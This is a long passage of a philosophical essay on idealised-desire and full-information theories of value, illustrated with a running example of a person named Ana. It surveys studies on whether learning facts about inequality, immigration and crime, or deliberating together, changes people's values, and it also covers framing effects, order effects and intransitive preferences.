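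Another problem is how to present the facts. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objects that the same fact can affect people's desires differently depending on how they represent it. Suppose Ana enjoys lamb. A page of slaughter statistics does not change her appetite for it, but ten minutes of equally accurate film from an abattoir ends it. Brandt would prefer the film because it is more vivid. But a film about a shepherd's family and their Easter dinner could be just as vivid and accurate, and the instruction to be as vivid as possible does not determine which film Ana should watch, or how many times.

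Ana could watch both, but she would have to see one first, and watching the abattoir twenty times and the dinner once might leave her with different tastes from the reverse. Under Sobel's standard she has a better rule. She would choose whatever gives the most accurate impression of what an option would be like. That works well when the question is whether she would enjoy a job or a holiday. With the lamb, she could know exactly what dinner would be like and still not know how long to spend thinking about the abattoir.

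### Being wrong about one's own values

Ana has opinions about what she values as well as feelings, and those opinions can be false. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky argues that people can be wrong about their own norms. He is answering an objection from the philosopher Richard Chappell. Suppose Bob says abortion is wrong, and this means only that Bob's own norms prohibit it. Then Sally seems unable to disagree, since Bob surely knows his own norms. Yudkowsky replies by comparing a person's morality to a very short computer program that prints an astronomically long output. Bob has the program, but he has not seen everything it will print.

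Yudkowsky describes several ways Bob could be wrong. He might believe that fetuses are aware of the outside world, and correcting that might change only his instrumental values. He might have decided what makes something a person while he was confused about consciousness, and understanding it better would change the terminal values he professes. He might have disowned his Christian upbringing without noticing that it still affects how he weighs one consideration against another. Or he might believe that God's word determines what is right, and so have adopted rules he would otherwise never have accepted.

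Arbital adds the case of a person who wants to outlaw green shoes and sincerely believes their motives are good. If they could read a printout of their own emotions, they would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes and would change their mind.

The printout has this effect only because the campaigner disapproves of acting from bitterness. Someone who thought bitterness was as good a motive as any would read it and carry on as before. Similarly, learning how his upbringing influenced him changes Bob's view only if he already rejects that influence. In these cases self-knowledge changes one value with the help of another, so two people could learn the same thing about themselves and respond in opposite ways.

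Chappell replied in the comments that argument can't change some people's minds. If Bob held inconsistent views that only brain surgery could change, Chappell would still call him mistaken, and he doubted whether Yudkowsky could. Other influences change a person's mind without correcting anything. A pill could make Ana approve of murder, and an image that scrambled her brain might do the same. Arbital's solution is to count only the arguments that a person would endorse as valid. That excludes the pill, but it again relies on what the person already endorses.

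### When the valued thing does not exist

Correcting a person's beliefs sometimes shows that something they value doesn't exist. Ana's church taught her that her grandmother had an immortal soul, and every November she lights a candle for it. Suppose there are no souls. Arbital recommends "rescuing" values like this one, and uses heat as an analogy. Someone who valued heat might be horrified to learn that it isn't fundamental. But the disordered motion of particles does everything that heat was supposed to do, so they can value that instead. People who stop believing in souls and think of one another as collections of atoms seem to do something similar, and they usually go on loving their families.

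Whether Ana keeps lighting the candle depends on why she lit it. If she wanted to protect her grandmother from suffering after death, she can stop, because nobody is there to suffer. If she wanted to feel close to her grandmother, she can continue. If she wanted her grandmother's soul to flourish, she may keep that wish even though nothing can satisfy it, just as someone can long to visit a city that no longer exists.

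A god can be harder to replace, since a believer may value many other things only because God wills them, and would lose those values along with the belief. If Ana stopped believing, she would still wince at a patient's pain, because that reaction never depended on a commandment, but she might no longer object to working on Sundays.

The self is harder still. Ana wants to go on living, and she imagines herself as a single inner thing that has been present since childhood. Suppose she learns that there is only a series of overlapping memories, habits and bodily states. Following the example of heat, she should now value whatever does the job that the self was supposed to do. But several things do parts of that job. Memory, character and body normally go together, yet if someone copied Ana, two people would have her memories and at most one would have her original body. Physics offered one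 obvious replacement for heat, whereas here Ana would have to choose, and her old wish to survive may not have been precise enough to decide for her. (Whether losing the belief in a unified self would also make her more generous is a separate, empirical question.)

### Railton's informed adviser

Suppose Ana+ is Ana with all the relevant facts. In the simplest full-information account, whatever Ana+ wants for herself is good for Ana. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong article by crazy88 and a co-author, shows that this works if Ana is about to drink a glass of bleach because she thinks it is water. But it fails if Ana wants to see a film and needs to look up when it starts, because Ana+ already knows the time and so has no desire to look it up.

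Philosophers call this sort of mistake the conditional fallacy. We imagined Ana better informed to find out what suits her, but doing so changed the situation we were asking about. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives a case in which tastes change as well as knowledge. An uneducated labourer's informed self has learned mathematics, come to enjoy proving theorems, and wants to solve a hard problem. We can learn very little from that desire about what would make the actual labourer's life go well.

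Peter Railton's solution, in "Moral Realism" (1986), was to turn the informed self into an adviser. As *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes him, we should ask the adviser "what he would want his non-idealized self A to want" if he were in A's position. Side by side, the two tests are:

Simple test: X is good for Ana if Ana+ wants X for herself.

Railton's test: X is good for Ana if Ana+, considering Ana's actual situation, wants Ana to want X.

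Ana+ may have lost her fear of dogs and be happy to walk to work through the park. But she knows Ana would arrive shaking, so she might want Ana to take the longer route for now, and perhaps to try Brandt's treatment. She would also want Ana to look up when the film starts.

Railton was defining a person's non-moral good, which is only part of what Ana values. Shemmer argues that even for this narrower purpose, the adviser needs some standard for deciding what to recommend. If John wants his neighbour to sweep their shared path more often, that doesn't show that sweeping is good for the neighbour. Likewise, an adviser who wanted leisure for herself and hard labour for Ana would seem cruel, and we would not conclude that hard labour was good for Ana. The natural remedy, requiring Ana+ to be benevolent, makes the definition circular, because being benevolent means trying to promote Ana's well-being,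 which the test was supposed to define.

Shemmer also imagines an adviser who undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require. The adviser now wants his ordinary self to convert as well, though the ordinary self seems to have no good reason to. So an adviser can make no factual mistake and still recommend things that his ordinary self could reasonably refuse.

### Would Ana share her adviser's concerns?

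The philosopher Connie Rosati makes a related objection. Norlin (1995), in a review of her paper, describes a person who freely points out their friends' faults. The adviser, an imagined version of this person who fully understands how the friends feel, must empathise with them and will therefore want the person to be more tactful. But a person without empathy may have no reason to care what an empathetic adviser wants, just as someone who hates chocolate does not have to order a chocolate dessert because an imaginary self who loves it would want it.

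If someone can fully understand another person's pain only by feeling some of it, then value reconstruction cannot fully correct a psychopath's beliefs without also changing their emotions. Giving them full information would mean giving them pity. They would become kinder, but only because the procedure added an emotion they lacked. If they can understand the pain without feeling it, as S.M. understood fear, the procedure can leave their emotions alone and they may go on not caring.

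Norlin suggests a more modest definition, on which a person is fully informed when they know everything they are capable of knowing. He thinks Rosati might accept an account like that. It would protect the tactless person from an adviser with alien feelings, but two people with different capacities would then end up with different information. Beaulieu (1997) replies to another of Rosati's arguments, that a full-information account cannot accommodate a person's ideals about what kind of person to be. He treats those ideals as part of the person's existing motivations. If the tactless person wishes they were kinder, the empathetic adviser can appeal to a motivation they already have.

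### Can one mind compare many lives?

The adviser is supposed to know what every life open to Ana would be like. Sobel argued in 1994 that this may be impossible, because some experiences can be known only by having them, and having one can change what another is like. For example, someone who has already kissed one person can't find out what it would have been like to have their first kiss with someone else.

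As crazy88 explains, Sobel considered using amnesia to avoid this problem. The adviser lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and so on, then recovers all the memories at the end. Sobel found this unsatisfactory because remembering a life after living many others may be quite different from living it. The process might also drive the adviser mad. Even if it did not, her views would change over time, and there would be no obvious reason to trust her on one day rather than another. She might also decide, after experiencing near-perfect lives, that ordinary Ana would be better off dead.

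Rosati doubts that such an adviser could have a point of view. Ana might have to choose between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of deliberate insensitivity. To appreciate each life properly, the adviser has to be the sort of person it suits. But an adviser who can become either sort at will may have no settled character on which to base a preference between the two lives. Norlin responds that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible.

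More imagination would not solve every case. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes someone who is considering marriage and knows that they will prefer being single if they marry, and being married if they stay single. This person already has the relevant information about their future preferences but lacks a settled preference to judge by.

In the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky replied to Sobel that someone who has lived a life is not always its best judge. If he became a heroin addict, he would think heroin was wonderful, and he does not want that opinion to count as a reason to give him heroin. He would prefer an adviser who uses his present values to judge possible experiences. Such an adviser would keep Ana from heroin, but could also keep her from pineapple, or from any life she would be right to love but cannot yet appreciate.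 To prevent this, her present values would have to include some basis for distinguishing a worthwhile new experience from an addiction.

His answer to the worry about death is more convincing. People feel losses about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as gains of the same size. Suppose the adviser's life is worth 100 and Ana's is worth 60. Moving to Ana's life would be a loss of 40, which at the upper figure feels like a loss of 100, so the adviser gives Ana's life a value of

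100 − (2.5 × 40) = 0.

But Ana has lost nothing, and her life is still worth 60. Yudkowsky would have the adviser compare outcomes directly, rather than from her own position, and give her an accurate picture of how Ana experiences her life. This kind of correction is needed anyway, because preferences that depend on the starting point can lead people through a series of choices that ends where it began.

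*Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post about Sobel's argument, collects other replies. Mark Murphy notes that a theory that requires less than full information may escape the problem altogether. Stephen Campbell proposes ranking lives by comparing them in pairs and awarding points, and says the ranking could be accurate without being perfectly precise. Anton Tupa thinks an adviser could judge a life from a good description, without adopting the point of view of the person living it. One reader said it was easy to see that a day with a good book was better than a day of being beaten up by angry baboons, and another answered that solving an easy case does not mean one can solve every case.

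The objection is strongest for the largest choices. Ana can find out that the charity is wasting her money, or that Clara is innocent, without living a thousand lives. She might need to live them to decide whether to become a nun or an explorer, and even then it may be that neither life is better for her than the other.

### Why correct the desires at all?

A blog post, *Ideal Decisions* (2005), asks whether something is in a person's interests because their idealised self would choose it, or whether their idealised self would choose it because it is in their interests. The philosopher David Enoch developed this kind of question into an objection in "Why Idealize?" (2005). It makes sense to check a watch's battery before reading the time, because the time does not depend on the watch and a charged watch is more likely to show it correctly. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading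 would be right and charging the battery would be pointless. Likewise, if Ana's desires determine what is good for her, it is unclear why they should be corrected before they are consulted. Correcting them seems to assume that there is already a right answer for her desires to track.

Sobel agrees that there is something to track, but he thinks it is what the options are really like. He compares the process to finding out which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might change the order of the flavours, have the person cleanse their palate between them, and make sure that toothpaste has not affected the first taste. They can do this without knowing in advance which flavour the person likes best. Similarly, a woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without realising that they are incompatible. Sobel argues that, in a sense, she wants the marriage she falsely imagines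 rather than the marriage as it would actually be.

Sobel's argument is a good reason to correct Ana's beliefs about the charity and about Clara, but it does not justify every improvement philosophers have wanted to make. Ana already pictures the labrador accurately, so the argument gives her no reason to get rid of her fear. It also does not show that Ana+ should be calmer, more consistent or more empathetic than Ana, except where those qualities help her see the options as they are.

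Enoch's objection is also limited to theories on which idealised desires make things good, and he concedes that a theory presented openly as a revision of our ordinary idea of value is in a better position. Value reconstruction just predicts what Ana would want, so his objection matters here only if somebody proposes to act on the prediction for her sake.

### Which informed self should she listen to?

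Some philosophers who are attracted to idealised preferences also worry that there are many possible informed versions of Ana. One might learn about distant famines before her brother's shame, and another might learn about them in the opposite order. A third might live for a thousand years, and a fourth might have a vastly enlarged brain and concepts that the original Ana could never understand. It is unclear what Ana should do if this fourth version advises her that nothing matters as much as a certain arrangement of prime numbers.

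The choice of experiences raises the same difficulty. Suppose a year alone at sea reliably turns kind people into contented egoists, without giving them any false beliefs. Full experience would presumably include that year. Before the voyage, Ana would say it was going to damage her, but afterwards she would say she finally saw things clearly. Even if she predicted its effects perfectly in advance, she might still not know which judgment to accept.

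Ana can't use the facts to decide which informed self to listen to, because both selves know them. She could rely on her present views about which changes to trust, but those views may conflict and she may come to regret them. She could ask what she would trust if she were wiser, but then she would need to know which changes would make her wiser. The later Ana's approval of the process doesn't help much, since the egoist approves of the voyage and someone who had been brainwashed might approve of the brainwashing. So choosing between the two selves already involves a value judgement.

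This may matter less if the informed selves mostly agree, perhaps because the order of learning makes little difference. Even if they disagree about a great deal, perhaps none of them would torture a cat for fun, and Ana could safely accept that much from them. She can also treat them as advisers whose opinions she considers but need not obey. All of them would tell her to stop paying the charity and to forgive Clara. They would disagree about the voyage, so she would have to decide whose advice to trust before any of it could help her.

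## Whether learning the facts reduces disagreement over values

If people disagree about values mainly because some of them hold false beliefs, they should disagree less once they learn the truth. Nobody can give Ana and Ben every fact, but researchers can test this on a smaller scale. They can check whether groups who disagree about a moral question also disagree about the facts, or they can give people accurate information and see whether their attitudes change.

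Learning the facts can change people's attitudes without reducing their disagreement. Suppose Ana's support for a policy is 7 out of 10 and Ben's is 3. If learning the facts lowers both scores by 2, Ana and Ben are still 4 points apart.

### Brandt among the Hopi

Richard Brandt, whose later theory of rational desire depended on people considering the facts vividly, tried the first method in the 1950s. Anthropologists had described many moral differences between cultures, but they had seldom recorded how far those differences depended on religious or other factual beliefs. So Brandt did fieldwork among the Hopi of the American Southwest and published the results in 1954.

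Doris and Stich (2005), in *As a Matter of Fact*, describe Brandt's main example. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to a string and played with them so roughly that few survived for long. One man told Brandt that nobody objected. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain why, such as that birds felt no pain or that animals who suffered would be rewarded in an afterlife, but his informants believed neither. They even seemed to think of animals as closer to humans than the average white American did. Brandt concluded that the two groups had a "basic difference of attitude", though he warned that ethnography left room for doubt.

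Brandt could rule out only the explanations he thought of. His informants might also have known that a bird feels pain but not pictured that pain vividly. A Hopi visitor to a Chicago slaughterhouse might have drawn similar conclusions about white Americans. Perhaps both groups had much the same sympathy for animals, but their customs directed it towards different animals.

### Honour and insult in the American South

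Doris and Stich find a second example within one country. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argued in 1996 that white southerners in the United States still have a culture of honour, in which a man must answer an insult or look weak. They traced it to settlers from remote parts of Britain who kept herds. Herds are much easier to steal than land, and these settlers could not rely on the law to stop thieves. Herding has largely disappeared from the South, but white men there are still more likely than white men elsewhere to be involved in killings that start with an argument, though not in killings during robberies.

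Nisbett and Cohen sent hundreds of employers a letter from an invented job applicant with a criminal conviction. In one version, he had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted in a bar of sleeping with his fiancée and dared him to step outside. In the other, he had stolen a car when his family needed money. In the 112 replies they analysed, southern employers were more sympathetic than northern ones towards the killer, and one southern employer called the fight "just an unfortunate incident" and invited him to visit. Employers in the two regions treated the thief similarly.

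In another experiment, white male students from the American North and South, all at the University of Michigan, gave a saliva sample, then walked down a narrow corridor where a man working for the researchers bumped into them and swore at them. By the second sample, levels of testosterone and the stress hormone cortisol had risen sharply among the southerners and changed much less among the northerners.

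The philosopher Richard Boyd claimed that people who agreed on the non-moral facts would have almost no ordinary moral disputes. Doris and Stich can't think of a fact that would settle this dispute. Employers in both regions presumably accepted that the applicant had killed a man and that the man had provoked him. Doris and Stich grant that southerners might change their minds if they became vividly aware of how much violence their code causes, but they think anyone who predicts this needs to argue for it.

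But Nisbett and Cohen's own explanation suggests a factual belief that could divide the regions. In a herding community, a man who ignored an insult might well have lost his animals. Some southern employers may still believe that a man who walks away from a fight will face something worse later, and the letters did not test for this. If they do, and the belief is no longer true, learning the truth might change their attitude. Or the code may have remained after the belief was gone, just as Ana still fears dogs she knows are harmless. The hormone results fit both accounts, because people react quickly both to real dangers and to old associations.

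Doris and a later co-author, Alexandra Plakias, also used a study in which researchers asked participants about the facts directly. Fitzpatrick (2014) describes it in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*. Chinese students and American students of European descent read about a town where the authorities framed an innocent man for a murder to prevent riots that would have killed many people. The Americans tended to say this was wrong, and the Chinese students that it was right. Yet the two groups gave similar answers when asked whether the man would suffer and whether the riots would cause suffering. They might still have disagreed about a fact the researchers didn't ask about, such as whether the authorities could keep the framing secret.

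Fitzpatrick also reports doubts about how deep these disagreements go. Southerners may be more willing to forgive a violent act without thinking it permissible. The Chinese students tended to blame the townspeople for the innocent man's punishment, so they presumably cared what happened to him. Perhaps both groups valued his liberty and the town's peace but weighted them differently. That disagreement would be milder than one between people who share no values, but correcting their beliefs might not end it, just as it would not end Ana and Ben's disagreement about punishing the thief.

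### Facts about inequality

Experiments that give people new information avoid the need to guess which beliefs matter. Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015), in *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans online and randomly chose around half of them to receive information first. These people saw where their household stood in the income distribution and what they would have earned if growth since 1980 had been evenly shared. They also saw a chart in which the economy had grown faster when top tax rates were high, and learned that the estate tax, a tax on what people leave when they die, applied to only the largest 0.1% of estates.

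| View | Without the information | Effect of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality is a "very serious" problem | 28.5% | +10 points |
| Preferred average tax rate for the richest 1% | 30.2% | +0.9 points |
| Income taxes on millionaires should rise | 74% | +5 points |
| The minimum wage should rise | 69% | +3 points |
| The estate tax should rise | 17% | +36 points |

People became much more worried about inequality, but their views on policy hardly changed, except on the estate tax. Most of them had badly overestimated how many estates pay that tax, so their opposition to it seems to have depended on a mistake, much as Ana's donations did.

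The way the number was presented also affected support. A later experiment with 1,777 people compared two versions. Four neutral sentences added 38 percentage points to the share of people who knew how few estates pay the tax, and 11 points to support for increasing it. A version that also included a picture of a mansion and a remark about levelling the playing field raised knowledge by less, 32 points, but raised support by 29.

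The small effects on other policies don't show that people's values stayed the same. Many respondents distrusted the government, and the information made them trust it even less. Suppose someone rates the importance of reducing inequality at 10 and thinks a government programme has a 0.3 chance of working. Their support for it is

0.3 × 10 = 3.

After seeing the figures, they rate the importance at 14 but the chance of success at only 0.2, so their support becomes

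0.2 × 14 = 2.8.

They care more about inequality but support the programme slightly less. Even their extra concern need not be a new terminal value, since they may have always disliked inequality and only now learned how much there is.

### Facts about immigrants

Americans tend to overestimate how many immigrants live in their country. John Sides reports in Good Authority, a political science site, that Americans in one study put the immigrant share of the population at 28% when it was 12%. If people oppose immigration partly because they think there are so many immigrants, learning the true figure should make them less opposed.

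*The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven experiments over 11 years that tested whether telling Americans the true size of the immigrant population changes their attitudes to immigration. Participants usually received the correct percentage in a question asking whether they had heard a news story about it. In one experiment, seeing the percentage lowered people's estimates by 6 points, or by 11 points if they had made a guess just before. Their attitudes to immigration barely changed.

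Individual experiments also gave results in different directions. A 2016 draft by Hopkins and colleagues covers four of them, which used a five-point scale where 5 means that immigration should fall a lot. In 2006, people who guessed the figure and then learned the truth averaged 3.74, compared with 3.51 for those who only guessed. In 2008, people who received the true figure averaged 3.53, compared with 3.83 for those who only guessed. Two larger experiments in 2010, with 957 and 906 respondents, gave a combined difference of 0.10 toward restriction, which could easily have been chance. Correcting people who had greatly overestimated the figure had no more effect than correcting anyone else.

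Hopkins and colleagues suggest that people's attitudes may cause the overestimates, rather than result from them. Similarly, Ana could have disliked Clara first and then found it easy to believe that Clara had told her brother not to call. The number of immigrants may also have been the wrong fact to correct. Sides mentions another study in which a broader set of facts, including how well immigrants integrate economically and learn the language, did increase support for immigration.

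People may also accept a fact and then change the standard they apply to it. In *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026) analysed the answers of 962 Americans, split almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans. They told everyone that 8.6% of white Americans received food stamps, government help with buying food. Some also learned the figure for Mexican immigrants, 15.15%. Those who had guessed too high lowered their estimates, but they were no more likely to want more immigration.

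The researchers then looked at what share of Mexican immigrants people thought should be allowed food stamps. Among those who had overestimated the most, the average answer was about 43% without the correction and 34% with it. Rovelo and colleagues interpret this as moving the goalposts. On their reading, these people could no longer object that so many immigrants received food stamps, so they lowered the share they found acceptable. Ana would be doing something similar if she learned that Clara was innocent and then started to complain about Clara's laugh.

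This evidence is tentative because the researchers had not planned to analyse that group separately, and the effect among everyone who had overestimated was only 2.8 points and not statistically significant. People may also have had a more innocent reason for giving a lower figure. Someone who learns that fewer immigrants receive food stamps than they had thought may infer that fewer need them.

### Fact-checks during an election

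In *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues tested fact-checks of Donald Trump during the 2016 presidential campaign. In two surveys, of 1,203 and 2,983 people, some respondents read an article in which Trump suggested that crime was rising. Others read the same article with official figures showing a long-term fall in crime, and a control group read about birdwatching.

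People then rated the change in crime on a five-point scale, with higher scores for a bigger increase. These are the averages in the smaller survey:

| Group | Birdwatching article | Article with fact-check |
|---|---|---|
| Trump supporters | 4.17 | 3.31 |
| Clinton supporters | 3.64 | 2.70 |
| Difference | 0.53 | 0.61 |

Both groups became more accurate, but the difference between them did not shrink. It grew slightly, which could be chance. Trump's supporters accepted the correction even though they rated the article less fair when it included the fact-check. Neither group measurably changed its opinion of Trump.

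In another experiment, the researchers asked 1,546 people to watch a presidential debate. That night, some of them read a correction of Trump's claims about jobs in Michigan and Ohio. The correction made the beliefs of both candidates' supporters more accurate. Five days later, Trump's supporters who had read the correction were slightly less likely to say he had won the debate, but it had not affected how they planned to vote.

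Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, found much the same when they tested 21 false claims with 17,681 people before the 2020 election. Fact-checks reduced belief in the claims by an average of 10.5 points on a 100-point scale, but changed feelings towards the politicians and groups involved by less than a quarter of a point.

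These are good tests of whether people accept unwelcome facts, but not of whether facts change values. A voter who supports Trump because of his tax plans has little reason to abandon him over a crime statistic.

### Can knowledge drive people apart?

The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues showed people a table of results that was easy to misread. When the results were about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers were more likely to interpret them correctly. When the same numbers were about gun control and crime, these people did much better if the correct answer suited their politics. As a result, the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed more than the least numerate ones. Kahan also found larger political differences over climate change among people who knew more science.

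If he is right, Ana and Ben might use their new knowledge to defend their existing views. But later researchers, including Ben Tappin and David Rand, have challenged the finding. In a large representative sample of Americans, they found no link between skill with numbers and politically biased reasoning. They have also argued that people can reasonably look harder at a result that conflicts with their beliefs, so uneven scrutiny need not come from party loyalty. Coppock and colleagues found that fact-checks made both Democrats and Republicans more accurate, even about claims that suited their own side.

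A well-informed liberal and a well-informed conservative have often read different newspapers for twenty years, so each may know hundreds of facts the other has never heard. After the procedure, Ana and Ben would both know all of these facts. Kahan's results show what can happen when people are partly informed, and the effect of knowing all the facts may be quite different.

### How many facts would it take?

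The information experiments usually correct a few beliefs and measure attitudes within minutes, but some researchers have surveyed participants again later. Coppock and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the effect on beliefs remained after a week or more. Kuziemko and colleagues tried to contact 1,039 of their respondents after a month, and 145 completed the second survey. Among those 145, 58% of the effect on support for the estate tax remained.

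A single fact could have an effect too small for such experiments to detect and still matter as part of a larger correction. Suppose someone's opposition to immigration depends on ten false beliefs, and correcting each one lowers it by 0.1 on the five-point scale. The combined 2010 experiments on immigration had a standard error of 0.07, so they would usually fail to distinguish an effect of that size from chance. But correcting all ten beliefs would change the person's opinion by

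10 × 0.1 = 1 point,

which is more than the effect of any single correction in those experiments.

That calculation assumes that the effects add up. If people find a new reason for their attitude whenever they lose an old one, ten corrections may change it no more than one would. To find out, researchers would have to correct many beliefs in the same people and keep measuring their attitudes.

### A weekend of facts and discussion

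Deliberative polling comes closer to this. In this method, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a representative sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, receives balanced information, discusses the issues and then answers the questions again. In September 2019, NORC's *America in One Room* project brought 523 registered voters together for a weekend to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. According to Helena, the organisation behind the event, a control group of 844 people answered the same questionnaires without attending. Helena later reported that three national experiments of this kind had reduced partisan divisions on many contested issues.

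The organisers held a smaller event in Philadelphia in June 2025, with 175 participants from Pennsylvania, according to Helena. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* announcement describes four days of discussion about immigration, the economy, health care and democracy. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that participants changed their minds about some immigration, election and education policies.

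These results are more encouraging than those of the information experiments, but the facts may not be responsible. Fishkin told Colorado Politics (2026) that participants hear arguments for and against a proposal as well as learning about it. They also spend several days with people they might otherwise have avoided. A voter who has had dinner with an immigrant may come home better informed, more sympathetic, or just unwilling to seem rude. The 2019 control group had neither the discussion nor the dinners, so comparing the groups shows the effect of the whole weekend. To isolate the effect of the facts, the organisers would need another group that received the same information but never met.

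People can also agree on a policy without agreeing on what they value. After a weekend of discussion, Ana might support admitting more refugees because she pities them, and Ben might support it because his hospital needs staff. Their questionnaire answers would match, but Ben might change his mind if the hospital filled its vacancies.

It is also unclear how long the effects last. Kuziemko and colleagues cite a British study in which participants spent a weekend with experts on crime and prisons. The effects had disappeared ten months later. Participants may have forgotten what they learned, or gone back to friends who shared their old opinions. Ana and Ben would not forget the facts, so their new attitudes might last longer, but their friends could still influence them.

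## How conflicting intuitions are settled without a moral theory

Ana's intuitions can conflict even if none of them depends on a false belief. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. She can flip a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In a second case, she can save the five only by pushing a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. She feels that she may flip the switch but must not push the man. *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues, 2016) reports that most people give these answers when they consider the cases separately. But Ana also feels that two cases with the same number of deaths deserve the same answer. She can't keep all three reactions, and she already knows every fact about both cases.

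### The same facts in different words

Sometimes the wording of a question is enough to make intuitions conflict. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group could save 200 people for certain, or take a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group had the same options described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In the first group, 72% chose the certain option, compared with 22% in the second.

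*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments of this general kind, with 49,564 participants. When different people saw the two wordings, their judgments differed by half a standard deviation on average. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish larger effects reduced this difference to 0.22 standard deviations. So wording does matter, though usually much less than it did in the 1981 experiment. The effect was not significantly smaller in cases where no lives were at stake.

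One reply is that the two groups had different beliefs after all. A reader may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. If so, correcting the misreading would remove the effect. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave the same people both wordings, in two similar disaster scenarios. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they point out that people who misread the words should misread them just as much the second time. But answers to the second question were closer to an even split than answers to the first.

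Ana would know that the two descriptions mean the same thing, so she would see that her answers had to match. But she wouldn't know from this alone which answer to change. She could become consistent by being either more cautious about the 400 deaths or more willing to gamble with the 200 lives.

### The order of the cases

In the same study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether people judge a case differently after seeing another one. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated the switch case and one of two others, in which the agent either pushes someone into the trolley's path or pulls a lever that drops someone into it through a trapdoor. They rated the agent's action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

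| Action | Average rating when seen first | Average rating when seen second |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping the switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Dropping someone through a trapdoor | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Pushing someone | 5.5 | 5.2 |

People judged flipping the switch much more harshly after reading about a push or a drop. As a result, 45% of those who saw the push first rated pushing and flipping the same, compared with only 24% of those who saw the switch first.

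The philosophers were no less susceptible than anyone else. Even among ethics professors, 26% gave the two cases the same rating when the switch came first, and 56% when it came second. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about these problems did no better. Wording affected them too, with 32% taking the gamble when the question was about saving people and 79% when it was about people dying.

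Half of the participants had instructions to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They spent about twice as long on the trolley cases as the other participants did, but the effects were just as large. A minute or two is very little time compared with what Ana would have, so this doesn't show that longer reflection would fail too.

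Other evidence suggests that these effects have limits. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, found in a large online study that irrelevant factors biased expert ethicists in some ways, but that the experts did slightly better than laypeople in some cases. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, argue that order changes judgements only of actions people normally accept, and only straight after a case where they reject the proposed action. The ratings above roughly fit that pattern. Those for the switch case changed most, but the other two also changed a little. If the pattern holds, Ana's refusal to push the man is likely to be one of her steadier intuitions.

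The order of cases would matter more if it also affected people's principles, because Ana would then apply those principles to everything she considered later. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that order substantially affected whether philosophers endorsed principles such as the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. The doctrine was endorsed by 62% after one order and 46% after the other. But in the later study the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference that could easily be chance.

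Schwitzgebel (2015) suggests that if order sways even experts so easily, their judgements may be too unstable to support philosophical theories. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) defends the view that people sometimes construct moral judgements in the moment, to suit the context and the task. If so, Ana may have no settled verdict about the switch for reflection to uncover.

Ana could avoid some of the trouble by considering both cases together, which Barak-Corren and colleagues found makes people more consistent. But nobody can keep ten thousand cases in mind at once, so she would still have to consider most of them in some order.

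### Preferences that go in a circle

Ana's preferences may also fail to form a ranking. Suppose she is choosing a holiday and cares about rest, novelty and company. Given two holidays, she prefers whichever is better in more of these ways.

| Holiday | Rest | Novelty | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake cottage | Best | Worst | Middle |
| City | Middle | Best | Worst |
| Group trek | Worst | Middle | Best |

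She prefers the city to the trek because it offers more rest and novelty. She prefers the lake to the city because it offers more rest and company. But she prefers the trek to the lake because it offers more novelty and company.

Someone could exploit this with what philosophers call a money pump. Ana has a ticket for the trek. She pays £5 to swap it for the city, another £5 to swap that for the lake, and another £5 to swap that for the trek. She is back to her original ticket and £15 poorer, although she made no factual mistake about any of the holidays.

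Once she notices the pump, she can refuse to trade. But she still has to go somewhere, and wherever she goes, there is another holiday she would prefer. She could change her method and give each holiday 3 points each time it ranks best, 2 when it ranks in the middle and 1 when it ranks worst. Each would then score 6, so the three would tie instead of forming a circle. That is a reasonable solution, but no fact about the holidays requires her to adopt it.

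Circles can also arise when people know all the probabilities. Take three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes. Lottery A pays £2, £4 or £9, lottery B pays £1, £6 or £8, and lottery C pays £3, £5 or £7. A pays more than B in five of the nine possible combinations, and the same is true of B against C and of C against A. Someone who always picked the lottery more likely to pay more would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around a similar paradox to look for circles in people's real choices.

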